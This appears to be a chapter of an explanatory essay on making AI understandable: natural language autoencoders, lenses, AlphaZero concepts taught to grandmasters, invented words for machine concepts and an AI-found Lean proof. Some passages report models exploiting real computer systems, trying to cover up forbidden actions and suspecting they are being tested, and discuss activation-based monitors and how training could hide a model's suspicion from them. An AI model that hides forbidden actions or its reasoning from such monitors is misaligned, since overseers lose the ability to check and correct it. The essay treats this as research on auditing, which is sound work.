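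Outside Anthropic, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models trained to give hints about a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, even though the verbalizers had been trained on the original models. However, a verbalizer might guess the word from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) decoded the difference between the activations of such a model and those of the original, and recovered the secret word for most models. This is stronger evidence that the word was not just guessed from the hints, because if both models read the same text, subtracting one set of activations from the other should remove much of what the hints contribute.

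### Reading activations with a lens

Lenses are a simpler way to put activations into words. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of a model and sends it straight to the final step, which normally chooses the next word, to produce a list of words with probabilities. The more recent Jacobian lens, from July 2026, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function would change if each input changed slightly. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens's readouts, along with sample passages and automatic descriptions, to choose neurons for their safety experiments.

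A list of words can't contain an invented quotation, but it also can't show whether a model suspects it is being tested or is helping a teacher write a test.

### Two teams change their aims

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both hoped to explain networks completely by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in a post that it had given this up as its main aim. The first of the post's eight authors was Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock procedure for addition. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. Also, when researchers switch off part of a network, the network compensates, so the experiment may not show what that part normally does.

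Partial understanding had proved useful. The direction that revealed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores, and concluded that it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks. Natural language autoencoders should be tested on practical tasks too.

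Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that it now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Models have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. This need is more urgent because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but turning its activations into text looks more feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

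Neither decision shows that complete explanation is impossible. Google DeepMind calls it one bet among several. Seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued that the prospects for complete explanation were much better than he had feared, but his evidence mostly concerns single neurons, not whole models.

### What a fluent translation adds

The natural language autoencoder's explanations are easier to read than those of any other tool for explaining opaque models. This helps auditors who don't yet know what to look for. For example, nobody would have thought to ask whether the model had mistaken an English-speaking user for a Russian.

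The same fluency makes the result look more like human thought than the evidence warrants. "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" implies a speaker who has a feeling and suspects a motive, but the activation is a list of numbers at a single token. Those numbers may encode something about staged situations and manipulation. The wording came from the verbalizer, which was trained on text Claude generated about what a model might be thinking. The edits and steering experiments support the general theme, but no experiment has tested whether the activation represents a self, as the word "me" implies.

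The text also leaves things out. A score of 0.61 means that 39 per cent of the variance in Opus 4.6's activations is missing from the reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some information may be impossible to put into words. If Fazi is right that networks use concepts we have no words for, those concepts would be in the missing part, and a reader of the English text would not notice their absence.

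Decoding each activation produces about 500 tokens of description, so decoding a 10,000-token response would produce 5 million. In practice, researchers decode a sample or have other models summarise the output, which adds another step where mistakes can enter.

The descriptions are good enough for researchers who treat them as leads and can test them, as Anthropic's researchers did with the training data and the calculator. They are much less suitable for people who take one striking sentence for the model's thoughts. The essay *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* praises the original paper's caution but complains that Anthropic's video about the method mentioned no limitations. The criticism is fair, though Anthropic's written announcement says that descriptions can be wrong and that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about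 a text.

A company could also be tempted to train models until their decoded text looked harmless. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that this would encourage models to satisfy the reader. An auditor could then no longer tell from the decoded text whether a model had stopped suspecting tests or its suspicion had become harder to decode.

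## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A natural language autoencoder can express only what English has words for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They taught some of these ideas to four of the world's best players without describing the ideas in words.

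AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search program uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves. Here, "knows" means only that AlphaZero's activations contain information that helps it choose moves.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

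The study starts with two overlapping circles, H for what people represent and M for what the machine represents. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes ideas such as king safety, which earlier researchers had found in chess programs. M − H is the part that only the machine has. The researchers' best-known example comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators.

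Schut and colleagues complain that most research on interpretability has tried to "shoehorn" the machine's knowledge (M) into its overlap with human knowledge. A researcher typically starts with a human concept, such as king safety, and checks whether the network represents it. This method can't reveal a concept nobody has thought of, and researchers may give an unfamiliar concept the name of the nearest familiar one.

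They cite the sanity checks on heatmaps and Bilodeau's theorems about SHAP as evidence that this approach has had limited success. These results show that certain tools are unreliable, but not that a lack of human concepts is the cause. Nanda and colleagues could describe the clock method of addition entirely in school trigonometry, although nobody adds that way.

Schut and colleagues also count new combinations of familiar ideas as part of M − H. This makes the category less exotic and explains how people could learn from it, which would be puzzling if human and machine concepts were incommensurable, as Fazi claims.

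### From a plan to a concept vector

The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they write as a list of numbers called a concept vector. To find one without human labels, they compare two continuations of the same position: the line AlphaZero's search chose and a line it rated clearly worse. If a concept motivates the chosen plan, it should be more strongly present at each step of that plan. They therefore look for the vector v that minimises

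‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those in the worse line. The dot product v · z is found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small makes v sparse, meaning most of its numbers are zero. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

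This invented example uses a layer with only three activations. It requires a difference of at least 1, because a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written.

| Step | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, −1, 1 |

The vectors (0, 1, 2) and (0.5, 0, 0) both meet the condition, because each gives differences of 2 and 1. The program selects the second because its numbers add up to 0.5 instead of 3. The concept then depends only on the first activation. The researchers mainly used a layer with 16,384 activations.

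They also compared the chosen line with worse lines that branched off later, which makes an accidental match less likely. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

The longer first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tests the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequalities held in 99 per cent of unseen cases for concepts such as which pieces are on the board, and in 76 per cent for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Strengthening the vector for a known strategic theme could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use these vectors. These results are good evidence for the method, but weaker evidence about new concepts, because the tests used known ones.

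### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers took two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions where the two versions chose different moves. By the usual Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

The researchers then tested whether another program could learn each concept. For each one, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers discarded 97.6 per cent of the concepts at this stage.

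The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games into the network, and counted the independent directions in the resulting activations. In the main layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and human games 7,857. For each concept vector, they then measured how accurately they could rebuild it from the leading directions in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both filters.

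A concept that passes the novelty test is uncommon in human games, but people may still know it. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely get to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky for a person to play. The researchers say their concepts often combine familiar elements in unfamiliar positions.

### Why AlphaZero withdrew its queen

In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are close to the black king, on the right-hand side of the board. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen to White's back row.

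Schut and colleagues explain that White cannot break through on the right. AlphaZero's plan is to move its pieces to the left, which is the only way for White to keep an advantage. The grandmaster who studied the position missed this idea and chose Rxh5, thinking it led only to equality.

The plan takes seven more moves in AlphaZero's main line. White moves one rook to e1 and the other to c2, puts a bishop on a4, and advances two pawns. The bishop then captures on c6, and Black's queen recaptures. White then moves a knight from c5 to b3, where it attacks a black rook. The knight had been blocking the c-file, so moving it also lets White's rook on c2 attack Black's queen on c6.

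Anyone who plays chess can follow this line, but it contains no rule for when to abandon an attack. The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. They suspect people miss Qc1 because they have already committed to attacking on the right.

In another position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, waits for Black to drive it away with a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's position matters later in the line, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn were not there. This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, because it answers the grandmaster's own question of why the bishop should go to g5 and not straight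 to e3.

### The study with four grandmasters

The first version of the study thanks the participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. It doesn't reveal whose results were whose. Each player studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The study had three phases:

1. The players solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and calculations.
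3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

Nobody described a concept to the players or told them which puzzles belonged together. Three players saw 36 puzzles each and one saw 48, counting repeats. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Right before teaching | Right after teaching | Reported change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
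| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The last player's reported gain fits 7 out of 16, not 7 out of 15.) Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One player who had missed the bishop's detour to g5 solved none of that concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of them afterwards.

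The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight gains and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across 13 concepts can't be lower than about 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

The study also had no control group. The researchers acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have just prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. A second group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before solving the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison only with the student programs.

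AlphaZero's move isn't always the best choice for a person. In one position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, but a grandmaster objected that other moves also drew and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero learned by playing an equally strong opponent, so its training didn't reward setting traps for a weaker one. Scoring grandmasters on whether they match AlphaZero's moves would count this sensible preference as a mistake.

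The results are an encouraging sign that people can predict a model, but they don't show that the players learned the concepts the researchers had found. Showing that would require more players and a comparison with people who had studied something else.

### What happened in Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a modern program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Human moves improved significantly after programs became stronger than people. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

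A move can be new to human Go and still be copied from a program's suggestion, so this doesn't prove that players understood more. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim, bears more directly on explanation. This earlier analysis of 1.3 million moves found that players improved once they could observe a program's reasoning, but not when they could see only its moves. The reasoning consisted of estimated winning chances and likely continuations, much like what the chess grandmasters saw.

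This suggests that professionals learned less from AlphaGo's famous games than from the tools that came later. But those tools also let players analyse any position as often as they liked, so the improvement could come from more practice as well as from better explanations.

### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters can learn a concept from puzzles because they can recognise a pattern from a few examples. Most people would need a name for the concept before they could discuss it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent such names. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.

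One of their reasons for proposing new words is that familiar labels mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling what it tracks sentimentₘ, with m for machine, would remind people that this probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. Another reason is convenience, since a word such as "house" saves a long description and can combine with other words, as in "houseboat".

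The method adds a new word to a language model. The model represents each word in its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers put the new word into prompts and pair each prompt with two responses, one that has the desired property and one that lacks it. They then adjust the new word's embedding until the model favours the desired responses. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt.

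Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, an open model from Google. One new word made it much more likely to write answers of a requested length. Another made it vary its answers. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had about a 20 per cent chance of including the right one. Random guessing would have a 69 per cent chance after 10. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma came much closer to the random rate.

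These two words convey human ideas to the machine. Only the third experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word, goodₘ, to stand for whatever distinguished the highest-scoring answers from the lowest. When they asked for "extremely goodₘ" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not goodₘ" ones. When they asked for an "extremely not goodₘ" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. It is informative that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but ordinary English can already express this.

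Hewitt and colleagues reply to four objections:

- **Larger models will come to think as people do.** They answer that models which surpass people will have more concepts that people lack.
- **Existing words are enough.** They concede that a long description may always be possible, but say that it would be too cumbersome to use.
- **A complete map of a network's parts would explain it.** They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm.
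- **Explanations should be as exact as possible.** They reply that nobody would study intelligence at the level of atoms.

The objection that existing words are enough is the strongest, because every result so far has a short description in ordinary English.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model can explain a new word itself. The researchers taught a small Gemma model seven words for simple properties, such as flattery or wrong answers. They asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. An accurate description should have the same effect as the word. In the table, 0 per cent is the model's normal behaviour and 100 per cent matches the training examples.

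| Property | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds right. It showed that the model often used "like" but couldn't identify this as the word's meaning.

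In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, which is a little strong, since a person might also guess that "a lack answer" leaves something out.

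All seven properties were human ideas that the researchers had chosen. The experiments show that new words can control a model, but they don't yet show that new words can teach people something from M − H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack.

### A proof with every step open

AlphaZero's reasons lie in activations that nobody can read directly, whereas anyone can inspect every step of a written mathematical proof.

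The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Up to a million, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes, and there are 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that for large x the difference is always less than √x ln(x)/(8π), which is about 550 when x is a million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. It came with a four-page note but no paper, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the checks showed the code states the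 hypothesis correctly and proves it without exploiting a loophole in the software.

People can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude or knowing how it found the proof. Yates adds that the result confirms hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis was true.

Understanding has come more slowly. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that no person has read the 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge can describe part of how the proof was reached. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't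 Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said he couldn't produce anything readable. He suspected most of the proof was unnecessary.

He seems to have been right. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both the original proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. At ten seconds a line, the original would take more than five years to read without a break, and the shorter version about 211 hours. Buzzard's remark was in the press the day before the shorter version appeared, so mathematicians may understand more by now. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof.

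Someone could confirm every step of the argument without seeing why it works. A mathematician who understood it could explain the main idea, say which assumptions it needs, and perhaps use it on another problem. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao's view that mathematicians should now put more effort into digesting proofs, so that a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. They are right that mathematicians want more than certainty, but they also note that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, which a Lean proof cannot have. It is clearer to call the result a proof that people don't yet understand than to deny that it is one.

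### Whether physics can do without understanding

Physicists disagree about whether they could accept an answer of this kind. Mario Krenn, who uses AI to design experiments, holds that physics must not accept solutions that nobody understands. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment. They argue that scientists would still be dissatisfied without knowing how it made its predictions. They propose that an AI has achieved scientific understanding only if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. Schut and colleagues attempted this kind of transfer in chess.

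Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, doubts that such understanding is always achievable, or even needed. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), he asks what it would mean to understand an AI's conclusions. If the right theory were too complicated for any person to understand, physicists who strictly refused to accept it for that reason would be left with a worse one.

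Krenn's position is stronger in physics than it would be in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a theorem holds in every case, but an experiment tests a theory only under the conditions somebody tried. The pneumonia model also predicted well, but it was wrong about what would happen if asthma patients stayed at home. People who know why a theory works are more likely to notice where it will fail.

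That is a good reason to keep studying a result nobody understands, but people can sometimes use the result before they understand it. If an AI designs a more sensitive detector, physicists can build it, measure its sensitivity and start collecting data while they work out why the design is better.
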